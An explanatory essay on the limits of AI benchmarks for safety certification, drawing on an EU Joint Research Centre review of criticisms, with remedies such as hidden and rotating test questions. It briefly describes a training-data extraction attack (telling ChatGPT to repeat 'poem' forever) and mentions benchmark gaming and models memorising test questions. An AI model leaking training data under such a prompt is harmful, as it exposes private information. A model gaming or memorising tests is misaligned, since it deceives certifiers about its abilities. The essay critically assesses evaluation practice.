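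A high score can also depend on a clue that won't be there when the model is needed. One image model scored well at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays by detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A hospital would want such a model for untreated patients, who have no drain.

Safety tests can miss faults that nobody thought to look for. In 2023, researchers found that telling ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever made it print several megabytes of sensitive training data. A certificate may stop being accurate after an update, since training that fixes one safety problem can make others worse. Illinois partly addresses this risk by requiring a new public report when a developer substantially modifies a model.

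These cases show how good test results can fail to carry over to real use, but not how often this happens. The most direct way to find out is to run a trial in which some people do a task with the model and others do it without, then compare the outcomes.

### The objections in the Commission researchers' review

Eriksson and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and grouped the criticisms of benchmarks under nine headings.

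Some criticisms concern how people make the tests. Designers often document their data poorly, leave contested words such as "stereotype" undefined, or build their own cultural assumptions into the answer key. Most benchmarks cover text, mainly in English, and their designers treat a single run as a full measure of ability. In one study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four came with the scripts needed to reproduce the results.

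Critics also argue that companies use benchmark scores to attract customers and investors, which discourages them from publishing weaknesses and rewards gaming the tests. In another study, only nine of 30 models came with a report on the overlap between their training data and the test questions. A test can also become a standard because a popular model happened to be evaluated on it, whether or not it suits the purpose.

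One of these criticisms is that benchmarks discourage originality among researchers. If scientists can publish in leading venues only by beating the best score, their safest choice is to improve a proven method slightly. Koch and Peterson, whom the review cites, partly blame this pressure for the rapid decline of several other approaches to AI after deep learning became popular around 2014.

The last two headings are the speed of AI development, which makes tests obsolete, and the difficulty of foreseeing what could go wrong.

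The review is a better guide to which problems exist than to how common they are, because it includes only work that was mainly about the flaws of benchmarks. The search started from well-cited critical papers and followed their references and citations. The review leaves out most papers that proposed new tests.

Some of the objections also matter less for a pass mark than for a ranking. When almost every model scores near the maximum, a test can no longer show which is best, but it can still screen out models that fall short, just as a driving test keeps incompetent drivers off the road even though most competent ones pass. Contamination is a more serious problem for certification, because a model that has memorised the questions may pass without the ability that the certificate is supposed to guarantee.

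In their review, Eriksson and colleagues argue that benchmarks aren't ready to be the only source of safety assurance, or even the main one. The arithmetic of pass marks supports this view, as does the fact that passing a test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

### The case for standard tests and how to improve them

Standard tests make AI models comparable. If two developers run different tests and each reports that its model is safe, a buyer can't tell which model did better. Running both models on the same questions under the same conditions at least shows the buyer how they differ on those questions.

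Benchmarks can be cheap enough to repeat after every update, whereas a panel of experts may need weeks to examine one version. This advantage is smaller for agents, whose tests are often expensive. Eriksson and colleagues also note that some evaluations of language models take weeks or months.

Public accountability is the best argument for a standard test. If the questions and scoring rules are available, anyone who doubts a published score can rerun the test, which isn't possible with a private judgement. A written requirement is also harder to dismiss than a feeling, such as the unease some of OpenAI's testers felt before the GPT-4o update.

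Eriksson and colleagues point out that cars, aircraft and medicines have to meet strict safety rules, and see no reason AI couldn't have similar assurances. The remedies they found in the literature include hiding test questions, changing them regularly, combining several tasks into one test and having people question the system directly. They warn that it isn't clear how well these remedies work or how widely testers will adopt them.

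Hiding the questions makes it harder to train on them, but also harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the answer key. An independent auditor with access to the questions could check the key without publishing it.

Eriksson and colleagues most want a standard way to judge which benchmarks deserve trust, rather than one set of benchmarks for everyone. They warn regulators not to rely on how often researchers cite a test. California could move towards such a standard when it reviews the methods that verification organisations propose.

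Certifiers who use a pass mark can reduce the role of luck by limiting the number of attempts and using new questions each time. They could also publish how many attempts a system needed and the chance that a system slightly below the mark would pass.
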